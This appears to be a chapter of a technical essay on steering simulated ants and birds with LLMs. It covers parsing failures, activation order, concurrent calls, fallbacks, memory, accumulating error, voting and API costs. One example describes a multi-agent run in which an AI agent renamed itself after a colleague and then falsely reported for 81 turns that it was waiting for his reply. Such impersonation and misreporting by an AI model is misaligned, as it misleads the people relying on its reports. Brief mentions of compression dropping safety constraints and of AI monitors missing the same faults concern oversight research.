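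NetLogo could instead have the ant pick up food, drop food, drop pheromone, turn, and move last. Every action would then start from the position described in the prompt, and this only requires moving a few lines of code. Stating the present order in the prompt would also help, but GPT-4o would have to work out where the ant will be after each action, and its reply has no room for reasoning.

### Limits in the code and limits in the prompt

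The ant code ignores an impossible pick-up without reporting it to the LLM or the modeller. It prints "--- action pick-up-food" before checking whether there is any food, and does the same for dropping food. The log therefore records the actions GPT-4o returned, including pick-ups where there was no food. To count the impossible actions, a modeller has to add another line of code after the check.

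Ignoring the request does little harm here because the next prompt again states whether the ant is carrying food. It can do more harm when an agent acts on a plan. Ruan and colleagues give an example from SwarmBench's transport task, in which agents push a heavy block out of an exit. In round 58, one agent announced that it was moving to (4,3). It chose UP in that round and the next three, but in round 62 it was still at (5,3). It then noted that another agent was at (4,3) and chose UP again. The prompt listed the agent's past actions but not whether they had worked, so the LLM could learn of the failures only by comparing old views of the map. A message such as "UP: blocked by another agent" would have reported each failure directly.

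The actions agents complete can also matter more than the ones they choose. In SwarmBench's foraging task, the average distance agents actually moved was the measure most closely related to the score. Foraging also got worse with more agents, probably because they got in one another's way.

NetLogo doesn't check whether an LLM-steered ant should drop pheromone. It adds 60 units wherever the ant is when its reply includes that action, whereas a coded ant drops pheromone only when carrying food outside the nest. The rule against marking empty ground exists only in the prompt, so one mistake leaves a false trail for all the other ants.

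The turning limits for LLM-steered birds are also stated only in the prompt. In the flock code by Jimenez Romero, the coded birds turn through a procedure that caps each turn at the maximum, but NetLogo sets an LLM-steered bird's heading to whatever number the parser returns. If GPT-4o replies with a heading 90 degrees away, the bird turns 90 degrees in one tick. Turns beyond the limit may cause some of the LLM-steered birds' erratic flight. The printed headings would show how often these turns happened.

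Rejecting headings beyond the limit, as suggested earlier, would prevent such turns. The modeller could also cut them down to the limit. If *h* is the bird's heading, *d* the shortest turn to the heading in the reply, and *L* the largest permitted turn, the new heading is

*h*′ = *h* + max(−*L*, min(*L*, *d*)).

For the sample bird, flying at 138 degrees with an *L* of 8, a reply of 160 would become 146, which happens to be the right answer. Reducing the turn works less well for a nonsense number such as the cut-off heading of 14, where *d* is −124 and the formula gives 130, a turn in the wrong direction. Rejecting that reply would leave the bird at 138, which is closer to the right answer. A reasonable compromise is to reduce turns that slightly exceed the limit and reject those that exceed it by a lot.

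Any enforced limit also makes the LLM-steered birds behave more like the coded ones, so a study of whether an LLM can flock should report how often the limit took effect. Tuoti's herding model needs no separate limit because it only allows the LLM to change herd size by −1, 0 or +1. A flocking model could similarly let the LLM choose among a few small turns instead of naming a heading.

### One agent at a time

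The ants and birds decide one after another. According to NetLogo's dictionary, the agents in an `ask` command take their turns in a random order. Each LLM-steered ant senses its surroundings, waits for GPT-4o and acts before the next ant begins. NetLogo pauses while Python code runs, according to its *Python* documentation, so the ant's information is still current when it acts. Ants later in the order can smell pheromone that others dropped earlier in the same tick.

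Taking turns gives some agents an advantage. Mesa's *Agent Activation* tutorial illustrates this with a model in which every agent that has money gives one coin to a random agent. If agent B has no coins and agent A gives it one before its turn, B can pass the coin on in the same step. If B goes first, it has nothing to give. The tutorial recommends a new random order at every step, so that no agent always benefits from acting early. It also describes simultaneous activation, in which all agents first compute their next state and then change together.

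Whether a flock forms can depend on this choice. For example, two birds might be within sight of each other but not too close, with headings of 0 and 6 degrees, and follow only the alignment rule, with a maximum turn of 5 degrees.

| Who decides first | Headings after tick 1 | After tick 2 | After tick 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bird A (0 degrees) | 5 and 5 | 5 and 5 | 5 and 5 |
| Bird B (6 degrees) | 1 and 1 | 1 and 1 | 1 and 1 |
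| Both at once | 5 and 1 | 1 and 5 | 5 and 1 |

The two birds agree on a heading within one tick when they take turns, and the order determines which heading they end up with. They swap headings forever if they decide simultaneously, because each adopts the heading the other is leaving. Cohesion and a larger group would disturb this exact pattern, but simultaneous decisions can still make agents overshoot.

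In the published flock, birds change their headings in turn, so later birds' prompts contain the new headings of earlier ones. But no bird moves until all 50 have decided, so the positions in the prompts all come from the same moment.

### Many calls at once

Sequential calls are slow, so modellers often want to send all agents' calls together. The NetLogo code can't do this as written, because NetLogo waits for each call to finish and a single Python list holds the latest reply. NetLogo's *ask-concurrent* command simulates concurrency, but its documentation page advises against using it in new models.

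When the simulation sends the calls for several agents together, every prompt describes the state before any of them acted. Suppose ants A and B are on the same patch, which holds one unit of food. If they take turns, A picks up the food, B's prompt then lists a food concentration of 0, and B moves on. If the calls are sent together, both prompts list a concentration of 1, and GPT-4o returns an instruction to pick up food for both ants.

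If NetLogo carries out A's reply first, its check on the food makes B's pick-up fail, which keeps the total amount of food correct. Without the check, the patch would hold −1 units and the colony could bring home two units from a pile of one. But the check covers only the pick-up. GPT-4o probably also told B to drop pheromone, since B's prompt described it as on a food source, and NetLogo would then add 60 units of pheromone to a trail that leads to an empty patch.

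When two ants try to take the same food, the simulation needs a rule for which one gets it. It could choose at random, favour the ant that has searched longer, or give the food to neither. The simplest program carries out replies as they arrive, so the food goes to the ant whose reply comes first, even though reply speed has nothing to do with foraging. In a population with two LLMs, the ants using the faster one would win most conflicts, and a modeller might mistake this for better judgement.

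According to Mesa-LLM's *Parallel Stepping* documentation, setting one flag on the model makes the line of code that normally activates agents in random order run them concurrently. In each step, the example agent observes the world, waits for the LLM's plan and applies it as soon as it arrives. In the default parallel mode, which uses Python's asyncio, nearly every agent has observed the world before the first reply comes back, so each plan after the first acts on a world that may have changed. Under Mesa's simultaneous activation, by contrast, no agent changes anything until all have decided.

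In a hybrid population run with Mesa-LLM's parallel stepping, all the coded agents normally act before the first LLM reply takes effect. *Source code for mesa_llm.parallel_stepping* starts the agents in list order, without shuffling them. A coded agent with an ordinary step procedure finishes its whole turn as soon as it starts, while an LLM-steered agent has to wait for the network. If a coded ant and an LLM-steered ant compete for the last unit of food, the coded ant normally gets it, so a comparison of the two kinds would partly measure who moved first.

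Mesa-LLM also offers a threaded mode, in which the processor can switch between agents at almost any point. One agent can find a unit of food and another can take it before the first picks it up, so even a correct check may not be enough. In the default mode this can't happen if the code applies a plan without pausing for another call.

A safer design separates deciding from acting. The program sends all the calls, waits for every reply, shuffles the agents with a seeded random number generator and carries out their actions one by one, checking each against the current state. This takes no more calls, and the program waits as long as the slowest reply takes. SwarmBench uses a similar separation. All agents see the state at the start of the round, and the world changes only after every agent has committed to an action. Messages arrive in the next round.

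SwarmBench then resolves conflicting moves with a small physics engine. Each agent weighs 1 and pushes with a force of 2, so it can move itself and pass on a force of 1. The block in the transport task weighs 5, so five agents have to push it in the same direction in the same round. The engine groups objects that push against one another, works out how force passes between the groups, and selects the largest set of groups that can move together. Any simulation in which agents block one another needs a rule of this kind, but an ant colony simulation hardly does, because several ants can share a patch.

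A program can also check whether a reply is out of date. Just before carrying out the reply, it runs the encoder again and compares the new prompt with the one the LLM answered. If they are identical, the old reply is as good as a new one, because a stateless LLM would draw both from the same distribution. If they differ, the program can call the LLM again or skip the action. In the example with one unit of food, the food value in B's prompt changes from 1 to 0, so the program would discard B's whole reply, including the misplaced pheromone. There are at most 144 different ant prompts, so most small changes in the world leave the prompt the same.

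The test matters most in simulations that keep running while the LLM generates its reply. The birds fly one patch per tick, so two birds flying in opposite directions separate by two patches per tick. With a vision radius of 5, birds that start side by side lose sight of each other after three ticks. A reply that arrives ten ticks late may therefore be based on neighbours the bird can no longer see.

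### When no usable reply arrives

If the ant parser can't read a reply, the ant does nothing for that tick, so its next prompt is probably the same. The published ant code sets the temperature to 0.1, which makes GPT-4o likely to repeat the reply that failed. The ant could therefore stay stuck until another ant's pheromone changes its prompt or GPT-4o words the reply differently.

If the code can't read the model's reply for a bird, the bird keeps its old heading and flies straight on, because a separate part of the code moves all the birds. Its surroundings change, so its next prompt will usually be different. The same fallback of doing nothing makes an ant stand still.

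The function that reads the flock's log counts these failures as successes. The bird parser only cuts and trims text, which doesn't fail on ordinary text, so NetLogo prints "Parser ok" for every reply. NetLogo then tries to read the heading as a number, and prints "Error: parsing failed!" if it can't. Because the function counts "Parser ok" as a success, a failure rate measured with it would be zero.

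The ant code waits up to 15 seconds for a reply and the bird code up to 30. According to Debian's copy of the README for OpenAI's Python library, the library retries a timed-out request twice by default and then raises an error, as it does for lost connections, exceeded rate limits and server errors. With three attempts, a bird's call can hold up the simulation for about 90 seconds and an ant's for about 45. NetLogo reports Python errors as "extension exceptions", which the bird code catches when it reads the reply but not when it makes the call, so a third timeout in a row would stop the run. The library doesn't retry unreadable replies, because it treats any completed reply as a success.

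Modellers have four common fallbacks, and each biases the results in its own way.

| Fallback | Effect on an ant or bird | Bias |
|---|---|---|
| Skip the turn | The ant stands still, and the bird flies straight | Fewer active ants, and birds that turn too little |
| Repeat the last action | An ant that was turning left keeps circling, and one that was dropping pheromone keeps marking | Old decisions persist in new surroundings |
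| Apply the coded rule | The animal behaves like a coded one for that tick | The LLM looks more like the rules than it is |
| Ask again, with the error message | The animal acts on a later reply | Actions that the LLM tends to express wrongly become rarer |

Applying the coded rule when a reply fails keeps the colony working, but it also makes LLM-steered ants more like the coded ants they are being compared with. At the 16 per cent failure rate that Amit Verma measured for GPT-4o on harder schemas, nearly one decision in six would come from the coded rule, and a successful colony would be weaker evidence that the LLM can forage.

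Asking the LLM again after an invalid reply leaves the decision to the LLM, but it can change which action the LLM chooses. If GPT-4o replies "front" when it should write "none", a second request that doesn't explain the error may produce "left", and the ant turns when it should have gone straight. The error message should therefore list the permitted values and explain that "none" means no turn.

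Retries are less effective than a simple calculation suggests, because attempts are rarely independent. If each attempt failed independently with probability *f*, the chance that the first attempt and *r* retries all fail would be *f* to the power *r* + 1. For *f* = 0.16 and two retries, that is 0.4 per cent, with an average of 1.19 calls per decision. But in Verma's test, Claude Haiku 4.5 put every first reply in a code fence, so asking again with the same prompt would very probably have produced another fence. The retry needs a changed prompt, and where a simple repair such as removing the fence works, no second call is necessary.

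Failures are also likely to cluster in the densest parts of a flock, because birds with many neighbours are the most likely to have their rationales cut off and so lose their turns. An average failure rate of 1 per cent could then hide a much higher rate where flocking matters most. Published rates for one-off requests, like Verma's, can't show this, because in those tests a failed reply has no effect on the next prompt.

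For the ants, it would be sensible to try repairing the reply first, then ask once more with the error message, and if that also fails, make a random turn and step forward. The random move adds some noise, but it changes the next prompt, so the ant can't get stuck. The log should count separately the replies that the program couldn't read, those with values outside the schema, and those that requested something impossible, and record which fallback followed. With these counts for each kind of prompt, a modeller could see whether the fallbacks were shaping the colony's behaviour.

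## Feedback over many steps: memory and accumulating error

Each tick starts from what the previous tick left, so a mistake in one reply can affect later ticks. How long the effect lasts depends on what carries information forward and on whether the simulated world reduces or amplifies the mistake.

### What one tick passes on to the next

Information can reach a later decision through the environment, through variables the program stores for each agent, or through text the program copies into a later prompt.

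The ants rely mostly on the environment for memory. An ant carrying food leaves pheromone on the ground, and many ticks later the encoder turns that pheromone into the word "Left" in another ant's prompt. The trail is a shared memory of where the food is, although no ant stores the location or sends a message about it.

The ants' own variables store much less. An ant keeps its position, its heading and a flag for carrying food. The code by Jimenez Romero also records how many ticks each ant has been searching, when it picked up its food and which pile the food came from, but the encoder leaves these out of the prompt, so GPT-4o can't use them. A bird passes on only its position and heading, which its neighbours can see.

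Neither simulation copies earlier text into the prompt. SwarmBench does, by including the last few rounds, and so do Tuoti's herders, who have a rolling memory. In terms of the four functions introduced at the start, the encoder then takes a second input, the memory *m*, and a fifth function updates it:

*o*ₜ = encode(*s*ₜ, *m*ₜ)

*m*ₜ₊₁ = update(*m*ₜ, *o*ₜ, *y*ₜ)

If `update` is ordinary code that adds the latest action to a list, the memory is an accurate record of what the LLM chose. If the LLM writes the memory itself, one false note can mislead it for as long as the note stays in the prompt.

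### What stateless calls gain and what they rule out

When calls are stateless, a wrong reply can affect later calls only by changing the simulated world. If an ant turns the wrong way, the next prompt describes its new surroundings but not the reasoning that led it there. The prompt also stays the same length throughout the run, and the run can resume from any tick with only a saved copy of the simulation's state at that tick.

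But the LLM-steered ants are stateless. They have pheromone trails but no memory of their own, so they can't avoid ground they have already searched, notice that they are walking in circles, or return to a pile they have visited unless a trail leads there. Real ants can do some of this. A model in CoMSES, an online library of agent-based models, compares pheromone trails with the route memories of individual ants in a changing environment.

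A modeller can add some memory without adding a history. The ant code already counts the ticks each ant has spent searching, so the encoder could report that count as "short", "medium" or "long". With one more rule in the system prompt, an ant that had searched for a long time could ignore the pheromone and walk away from it. The number of possible prompts would rise from 144 to 432, still few enough to test one by one. The program would compute the search time, so the LLM could not make it up.

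### Histories, summaries and retrieved memories

The simplest text memory is the full history, which grows quickly. If each tick adds 100 tokens, an ant's prompt reaches 100,000 tokens by tick 1,000. Over those 1,000 ticks, the LLM would process about 50 million tokens for that one ant, compared with 100,000 if each prompt contained only the current tick. The history also contains the LLM's earlier mistakes, which it may imitate in its next reply.

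Shortening the history can make performance worse. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (Mittal, 2026), a study of 10,664 trajectories (complete runs of an agent through a task), compared three ways of presenting the same sequence of operations. The model received one instruction per turn with the full history, one instruction per turn with only a recent window of the history plus a carried-over state, or all the operations in a single prompt. The tasks included updating several account balances, following a variable through a series of assignments, and applying a series of edits to a short string.

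The full history gave the best results at every length. Each time the number of operations doubled, the odds of success fell by about 36 per cent with the full history and by about 50 per cent with the shortened history. The single prompt started with a lower success rate but declined at about the same pace as the full history. Mittal concludes that the number of steps, not the length of the text, causes the decline. With the shortened history, a model loses its earlier working, which it may need. These results don't count against the ants' encoder, which supplies no history, because NetLogo keeps track of the world and the model never has to reconstruct it.

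Summaries can omit rules that the agent still needs. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers on agents that perform long tasks, describes research in which compressing an agent's context silently removed safety constraints given at the start. A summary keeps what seems relevant to the task, and a prohibition may seem irrelevant until the agent is about to violate it. A simulation can avoid this by keeping standing rules in the system prompt, which the program sends unchanged with every call, and summarizing only events.

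The characters in Smallville used retrieval instead: a program chose memories by how recent, important and relevant they were. This keeps the prompt short, but a false memory stays in the store and can be retrieved at any time. *Behavioral Consistency Validation for LLM Agents* (2026) stores personality traits, which are more stable, in long-term memory. In its simulated stock market, traits such as aversion to losses and a tendency to follow the crowd guide each investor's choice of trading style.

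A larger memory may not prevent breakdowns. Vending-Bench tests models by having them run a simulated vending-machine business over more than 20 million tokens. Capable models made a profit in most runs, but every model had some runs in which it fell into a destructive loop and rarely recovered. These breakdowns were not clearly connected to the context window filling up.

### Lost turns and broken chains

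Ten LLM-steered ants make 10,000 decisions in 1,000 ticks. If 1 per cent of replies fail, the colony loses about 100 turns, or about ten per ant. If the failures are independent, the total will usually fall between 80 and 120. A colony that would have collected 85 units of food might collect one unit less.

Now suppose instead that an agent has to get 100 steps in a row right. If each step succeeds independently with probability *r*, a chain of *H* steps succeeds with probability

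*P* = *r*ᴴ.

If each step succeeds independently with probability *r* = 0.99, an attempt of *H* = 100 steps has a 0.366 chance of success, so almost two attempts in three fail. The chance of success drops to one half after about 69 steps, or after about 693 if the error rate is one in 1,000 steps.

The error rate is the same in both cases, and the difference lies in whether the agent can recover. Let *e* be the chance per tick that an agent on course goes off course, and *c* the chance per tick that an agent off course gets back. In the long run, the agent spends a share

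*e* / (*e* + *c*)

of its time off course. With *e* = 0.01 and an average of five ticks to recover (*c* = 0.2), that share is under 5 per cent. With *c* = 0 the agent never recovers, and every agent eventually goes off course for good.

An ant that takes a wrong step on its way home usually has a high *c*, because the nest scent is still there on the next tick. A bird's chance of recovery depends on where it is. In the parsing error described earlier, a missing brace turns a heading of 146 into 14. If the rest of the flock flies at 146, the bird is now 132 degrees off and needs 17 ticks to turn back at the permitted 8 degrees per tick. Meanwhile, it moves away from the flock at about 1.8 patches per tick. If it was at the edge and its new heading leads outward, it loses sight of its neighbours after about three ticks. Its prompt then lists no neighbours, so it has nothing to turn toward until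 it meets another bird.

Lost turns also do more harm when they cluster. If an ant's reply is unreadable on every tick, the ant can stand still for 100 ticks, which removes it from the colony for a tenth of the run. A log that records only the total would not distinguish this from 100 lost turns scattered across the colony.

### How long a false trail lasts

Mistakes can also persist in the environment. If GPT-4o tells an ant without food to drop pheromone, NetLogo adds 60 units to bare ground. With an evaporation rate of *v* per tick, and ignoring diffusion, the amount left after *t* ticks is

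60 × (1 − *v*)ᵗ.

The smallest amount that survives the encoder's rounding is about 0.005. The deposit therefore remains readable for

*t* = ln(60 / 0.005) / −ln(1 − *v*)

ticks. If the pheromone loses 10 per cent per tick, this gives 89 ticks, almost a tenth of a run.

The 10 per cent is an assumption. The code by Jimenez Romero takes the rate from a slider, and the listing doesn't include the slider's setting. A Julia-language relative of NetLogo's *Ants* has defaults of 10 per cent evaporation, 50 per cent diffusion and 60 units per deposit, but its demonstration run uses 5 per cent evaporation. The result depends heavily on this choice:

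| Evaporation per tick | LLM-steered ants can read the deposit until | Coded ants respond to it from tick to tick |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | tick 183 | 67–138 |
| 10% | tick 89 | 33–67 |
| 20% | tick 42 | 16–31 |

The coded ants respond for a shorter time because they ignore concentrations above 2 or below 0.05, which protects them from both fresh mistakes and faint old ones.

Diffusion makes the deposit fade sooner but spreads it further. At 50 per cent, each patch gives half of its pheromone to its eight neighbours on every tick. Under a bell-curve approximation, the peak concentration after *t* ticks is about 60 × 0.9ᵗ / (2.36 *t*), which falls below 0.005 after roughly 45 ticks, instead of 89 without diffusion. After 20 ticks, however, an LLM-steered ant can still read the smell about seven patches from the original spot, whereas a coded ant would respond only within about four. One mistaken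 deposit can therefore attract LLM-steered ants from a wide area.

Whether the false trail then fades or grows depends on what the visiting ants do. Suppose each false deposit leads other ants to leave an average of *R* more. If *R* is below 1, a single mistake produces an average of 1 / (1 − *R*) deposits in total, including the first, so *R* = 0.5 gives two. If *R* is 1 or more, the false trail can sustain itself.

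For ants that follow the system prompt, *R* is zero, since an ant that finds no food has no reason to drop pheromone. But a visiting ant's prompt differs from the one that led to the first mistake. It now contains a pheromone direction, with no food on the patch and none being carried. If GPT-4o wrongly responds to that prompt by telling the ant to drop pheromone, nearly every visitor will make the same mistake, and *R* could easily exceed 1. The coded ants can't make this mistake because their code lets them drop pheromone only when carrying food.

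Positive feedback can cause trouble even without mistakes. Another model in the CoMSES library shows that reinforcement can trap a colony in a local optimum, a food source that is better than nearby alternatives but not the best available. Adding a simple negative feedback based on real ant behaviour prevents this. In the NetLogo colony, evaporation provides some negative feedback. A modeller who lowers the evaporation rate to help the ants reach distant food also gives false trails more time to attract them.

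### How agents fail in long runs

Most measurements of accumulating error come from agents that complete tasks with tools, where a wrong step is harder to undo than in an ant colony. In Mittal's study, a geometric curve, *r*ᴴ, fitted success better than a straight line or a sudden threshold in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task. The fourth task is the closest to a simulation's closed loop. The agent follows a hidden chain of nodes and learns the next node only by inspecting the current one. The table gives the percentage of successful runs for chains of 2 to 16 steps, with models ordered by their results at 8 steps.

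| Model | 2 steps | 4 steps | 8 steps | 16 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 100% | 100% | 87% | 13% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 100% | 100% | 67% | 27% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100% | 93% | 67% | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 100% | 100% | 20% | 7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 100% | 7% | 13% | 33% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 100% | 73% | 7% | 13% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 100% | 47% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 20% | 53% | 0% | 0% |
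| Llama 3.2 1B | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

These figures fall faster than they would at a constant error rate. Qwen2.5-72B succeeded in 87 per cent of 8-step runs, so a constant rate would give 0.87², or about 76 per cent, at 16 steps, but the actual figure was 13 per cent. Across the long runs, average accuracy per step fell from 0.58 in the first third to 0.44 in the last. Agents rarely recovered after a first error, which means *c* in the recovery formula was close to zero.

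In 21 per cent of the trajectories, at least one turn could not be read as a valid action, and this was more common in longer runs. That is the share of whole trajectories affected, so it is not comparable with the 1 per cent failure rate per turn assumed for the ants. If each turn had an independent 1.5 per cent chance of failing, about 21 per cent of 16-turn runs would contain a failure. Even at 1 per cent, practically every ant in a 1,000-tick run would have at least one failure.

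The study's projections to longer tasks are unreliable, because it projects 42 per cent success on 8-step tasks from an average reliability of 0.61 per step, but 0.61 to the power 8 is about 2 per cent. Its measured curves are more useful, though all nine models are small or older, and the strongest models of 2026 should sustain much longer chains. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) cites measurements showing that the length of task that models complete half the time, measured by how long a person would need, has doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. If the geometric law held and the number of steps grew in proportion to task length, each doubling would mean half the error rate per step, and the success curve would keep its shape but extend over twice as many steps.

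Chen and colleagues are cautious about the law. They treat independent errors as a useful null model against which to compare real data. The alternative they see in the literature is that runs either go well or go badly wrong, and nobody can yet reliably predict which will happen. An average over simulation runs may therefore describe none of them, and a modeller learns more from the distribution of outcomes, or at least from the worst run.

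### Where the errors enter

In their November 2026 study, Wang and colleagues traced errors to their origin in 95 failed runs of six multi-agent systems. For each run, an LLM (Anthropic's Claude) read the whole record and identified the earliest fault whose consequences reached the final failure. The median fault entered 18 per cent of the way through the run, and the median gap between the fault and its visible symptom was 67 per cent of the run's length. People had already labelled a decisive mistake in 88 of the runs, and in 37 of these the LLM placed the origin earlier than they had.

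In 72 per cent of the failed runs, the record contained evidence against the mistaken belief before the run failed, but in 88 per cent of those cases no agent acted on it. Something flagged a problem in 31 per cent of runs, but no response removed the faulty state. Restoring an agent to its condition just before the fault would have fixed the problem in only 35 of the 95 runs. In 56 runs, the fault was in a plan or policy that the restored agent would have followed again.

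In one of their examples, an agent has to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where some files are. It renames its own chat account "Alex Turner", sends the question to someone else, and then reports for 81 turns that it is waiting for an answer. The mistake persists because the agent's belief that it has asked Alex stays in its history and nothing makes it check. A stateless ant carries no such belief from one step to the next. It could wait just as long if its surroundings stayed the same, but a change in them would change its prompt.

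Since the study includes only failed runs, it can't show how often agents recover from early mistakes. The annotations also came from an LLM, although the comparison with human labels gives them some independent support.

*Capable but Unreliable* (Lee, 2026) compared successful and failed runs of the same model on the same task. It used a benchmark in which 22 models attempted 108 tasks three times each, and selected the 515 combinations of model and task with both successes and failures. For each task, it defined the expected tools as those used in more than half of the successful runs. Successful runs kept closer to this set than failed runs did. The difference was indistinguishable from zero through the first half of a run, appeared three-quarters of the way through and was clear by the end.

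An unexpected tool call made the next call 22.7 percentage points more likely to be unexpected, from a baseline of 18.1 per cent. Lee describes this as self-reinforcing drift, but the reinforcement is fairly weak. If the effect works only through the next call, one unexpected call causes 0.227 + 0.227² + 0.227³ + …, or about 0.3 further ones. By the measure used for false trails, *R* is 0.227, well below 1. Some of the 22.7 points may also not be drift, since an unusual approach to part of a task can require several unusual calls in a row.

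The two studies seem to disagree about timing because they measured different things. If an agent misreads a number early but then uses all the expected tools, Wang and colleagues would record an early fault, while Lee would record no drift. An agent has also used too few tools after a tenth of a run for them to reveal much. Lee estimates from past runs that restarting the third of runs with the most drift, three-quarters of the way through, would raise their success rate from 44.9 to 53.7 per cent. Nobody had tested this when the paper appeared.

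*World Model Science* (2026) proposes measuring error more directly, by comparing the state of the world implied by an agent's replies with the true state at each step. This shows whether small errors fade, persist or grow into large failures. The comparison is convenient in a simulation because the program always holds the true state. In the ant simulation, a modeller could flip one reply in an otherwise identical run and count how many later decisions differ, if the model's replies are repeatable.

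### Voting on each step

Long chains can succeed if the program corrects errors as they occur. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) uses the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. GPT-4.1-mini made every move in a separate call. Each call received the strategy, the disk positions and the previous move, and returned the next move and the resulting positions.

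For each move, the program collected replies until one answer was *k* votes ahead of every other. If a single reply is right with probability *p*, and there is only one wrong alternative, the winning answer is right with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − *p*) / *p*)ᵏ).

With *p* = 0.99, requiring a lead of two votes raises the success rate of a 100-step chain from 37 to 99 per cent and takes only about two calls per step. With a lead of four, a chain of a million steps would also succeed about 99 per cent of the time. The experiment needed a lead of three and completed every move without an error.

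The formula assumes that errors are independent. In a check on 10,000 random steps, two separate runs never failed at the same step. But in the full experiment, Meyerson and colleagues found more steps with two wrong first votes than chance would explain, and one step took 18 rounds. Long or badly formatted replies were the main cause, so the program discarded them instead of repairing them. They reason that a model that gets the format wrong is more likely to have become confused. This is an argument in principle against the ant parser's generous repairs. However, if a model puts a code fence around every reply, the fence is a habit rather than a sign of confusion, and discarding those replies would leave no votes to count.

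Voting helps only if the right answer is more likely than the wrong one. With *p* = 0.4 and a required lead of two votes, the winning answer is right only 31 per cent of the time, compared with 40 per cent for a single reply. This limits voting in the ant simulation, because if GPT-4o misinterprets one of the 144 texts, nearly every vote at a temperature of 0.1 will repeat the misinterpretation.

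### Every ant making the same mistake

The same problem affects the colony as a whole. Ten people who estimate a distance independently will make errors in both directions, and their average will be better than a typical single estimate. Ten ants steered by the same model with the same prompt are more like one person asked ten times. If the errors of *N* agents have an average correlation ρ, their mean is only as precise as that of

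*N* / (1 + (*N* − 1)ρ)

independent agents. With ρ = 0.5, ten ants are worth 1.8 independent ones, and 1,000 ants are worth 2. And if all of them lean the same way, say by turning left whenever they should turn at random, averaging doesn't reduce the lean at all.

The ants receive few distinct texts, so the errors also depend on which texts are common. If π(*o*) is the share of decisions made on text *o*, and ε(*o*) the chance of a wrong reply to it, the overall error rate is

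Σ π(*o*) ε(*o*),

summed over all texts. One bad reply among 144 texts is an error rate of 0.7 per cent in a test that sends each text once. But if that text accounts for 30 per cent of decisions in a run, because most ants are searching bare ground, 30 per cent of decisions are wrong. The shares also depend on the ants' behaviour. A mistake that keeps ants near the nest makes the texts for ants near the nest more common, which gives the mistake more chances to recur.

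The biased turns near the nest in the eighth version of the ants' prompt were probably an effect of this kind, which would explain why they disappeared once NetLogo drew a separate random turn for each ant. Raising the temperature would also vary the replies, but they would still follow the model's existing biases, and invalid replies would become more likely.

Larger groups of LLM agents show uniform behaviour too. *Dynamics of Cognitive Heterogeneity* (2026) built simulated supply chains from identical LLM agents and reproduced the bullwhip effect, in which small changes in customer demand cause larger and larger swings in orders further up the chain. Each firm's orders are the next firm's demand, so the closed loop amplifies changes. Sharing information reduced the variance of orders in all four LLM set-ups, whereas studies with people have found mixed effects. The paper suggests that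 LLM agents may reveal the effects of sharing information more clearly. Uniformity could also explain the result, since identical agents tend to use the same extra information in the same way, and people don't.

In support of this, Chen and colleagues also give a mathematical argument that agents with different assigned roles will converge on nearly the same actions when their prompts contain little evidence specific to the role, because the model's general training outweighs that evidence. They report an experiment on AI systems that monitor other AI systems for harmful behaviour. For the same amount of computing, three different monitors outperformed by a factor of 2.4 three copies of one monitor, which tended to miss the same things.

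The position paper *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary* (2025) argues that uniform agents also make a simulation less worthwhile, because their collective behaviour tends to settle into predictable states that a modeller could often work out without running it. The paper describes differences between agents as a basic source of complex social behaviour. It notes that Schelling's model is a partial exception, because it produces segregation even when all agents have the same preferences.

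Uniform behaviour can be mistaken for herding, in which agents copy one another. *Behavioral Consistency Validation for LLM Agents* examines whether investors with a herding trait switch trading styles more often when more of the population uses the other style. More switching would fit herding, but identical agents reacting to the same price would also switch together. To separate the two, a modeller can rerun the simulation with information about other agents removed from the prompts. Copying should then stop, while uniform reactions to shared news should continue. In an ant simulation, the modeller can make the encoder always report "None" for pheromone. If ants in different places still turn the same way at the same moments, the shared model is responsible, since they receive no information about trails.

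## How many decisions to give the model, and what they cost

When an LLM steers an agent, the program makes one call for every tick of that agent's life. The number of calls in a study is

calls = LLM-steered agents × ticks × runs.

The price is the number of calls times the price per call, which depends on the number of input and output tokens, charged at different rates. If the simulation makes the calls one at a time, the waiting time is the number of calls times the seconds per call. Retries after failed replies add to both.

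### The bill for the ants and the birds

Jimenez-Romero and colleagues ran the all-LLM colony five times with different random seeds, which takes 10 ants × 1,000 ticks × 5 runs = 50,000 calls. A second variant, in which the LLM steered half of the ants, takes another 25,000. The flock, with five LLM-steered birds, 800 ticks and five runs, takes 20,000.

An ant's two prompts contain roughly 280 tokens and its reply 40. Anthropic's *Claude Haiku 5.5*, the overview page for a small model released in October 2026, lists prices from $0.10 per million input tokens and $0.50 per million output tokens. The model's tokenizer produces about 30 per cent more tokens than that of its predecessor, Haiku 4.5, so 350 and 50 are better estimates. The 50,000 calls then use 17.5 million input tokens and 2.5 million output tokens, and cost $3.00. On Haiku 4.5, with the original token counts and prices of $1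 and $5 per million, they would cost about $24.

Besides the visible reply, however, the output includes the model's reasoning, which users cannot switch off, according to Willison (2026) in *Introducing Claude Haiku 5.5*. At the highest effort setting, one drawing took 67,647 output tokens. An ant's decision needs far fewer, but even 300 reasoning tokens per call would add $7.50 to the $3.00. Haiku 5.5 stays cheaper than Haiku 4.5 for the ants as long as it uses fewer than about 840 reasoning tokens per call.

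The birds make fewer calls than the ants but cost more. With five neighbours in the list, a bird's prompt contains about 400 tokens, and the rationale takes at least 250. After the same 30 per cent adjustment, 20,000 calls cost about $4.30, three-quarters of it for output. Cost also grows faster than flock size if the space stays the same. Doubling both the LLM-steered and the coded birds doubles the number of calls and the number of neighbours in each prompt, so the neighbour lists use four times as many tokens.

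At these prices, time is usually the tighter limit. If each call takes one second, 50,000 calls in a row take 14 hours, and calls can be much slower. In the Schelling model of Blando and colleagues, where one agent used a local LLM, 20 runs of 61 calls each took 8,917 seconds, or about 7.3 seconds per call. The original model took about two seconds for all 20 runs. If all of the roughly 320 agents called the LLM one at a time, one run would take 320 × 61 × 7.3 seconds, or about 40 hours, and the 20 runs would take 33 days.

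### Reusing a reply when the situation repeats

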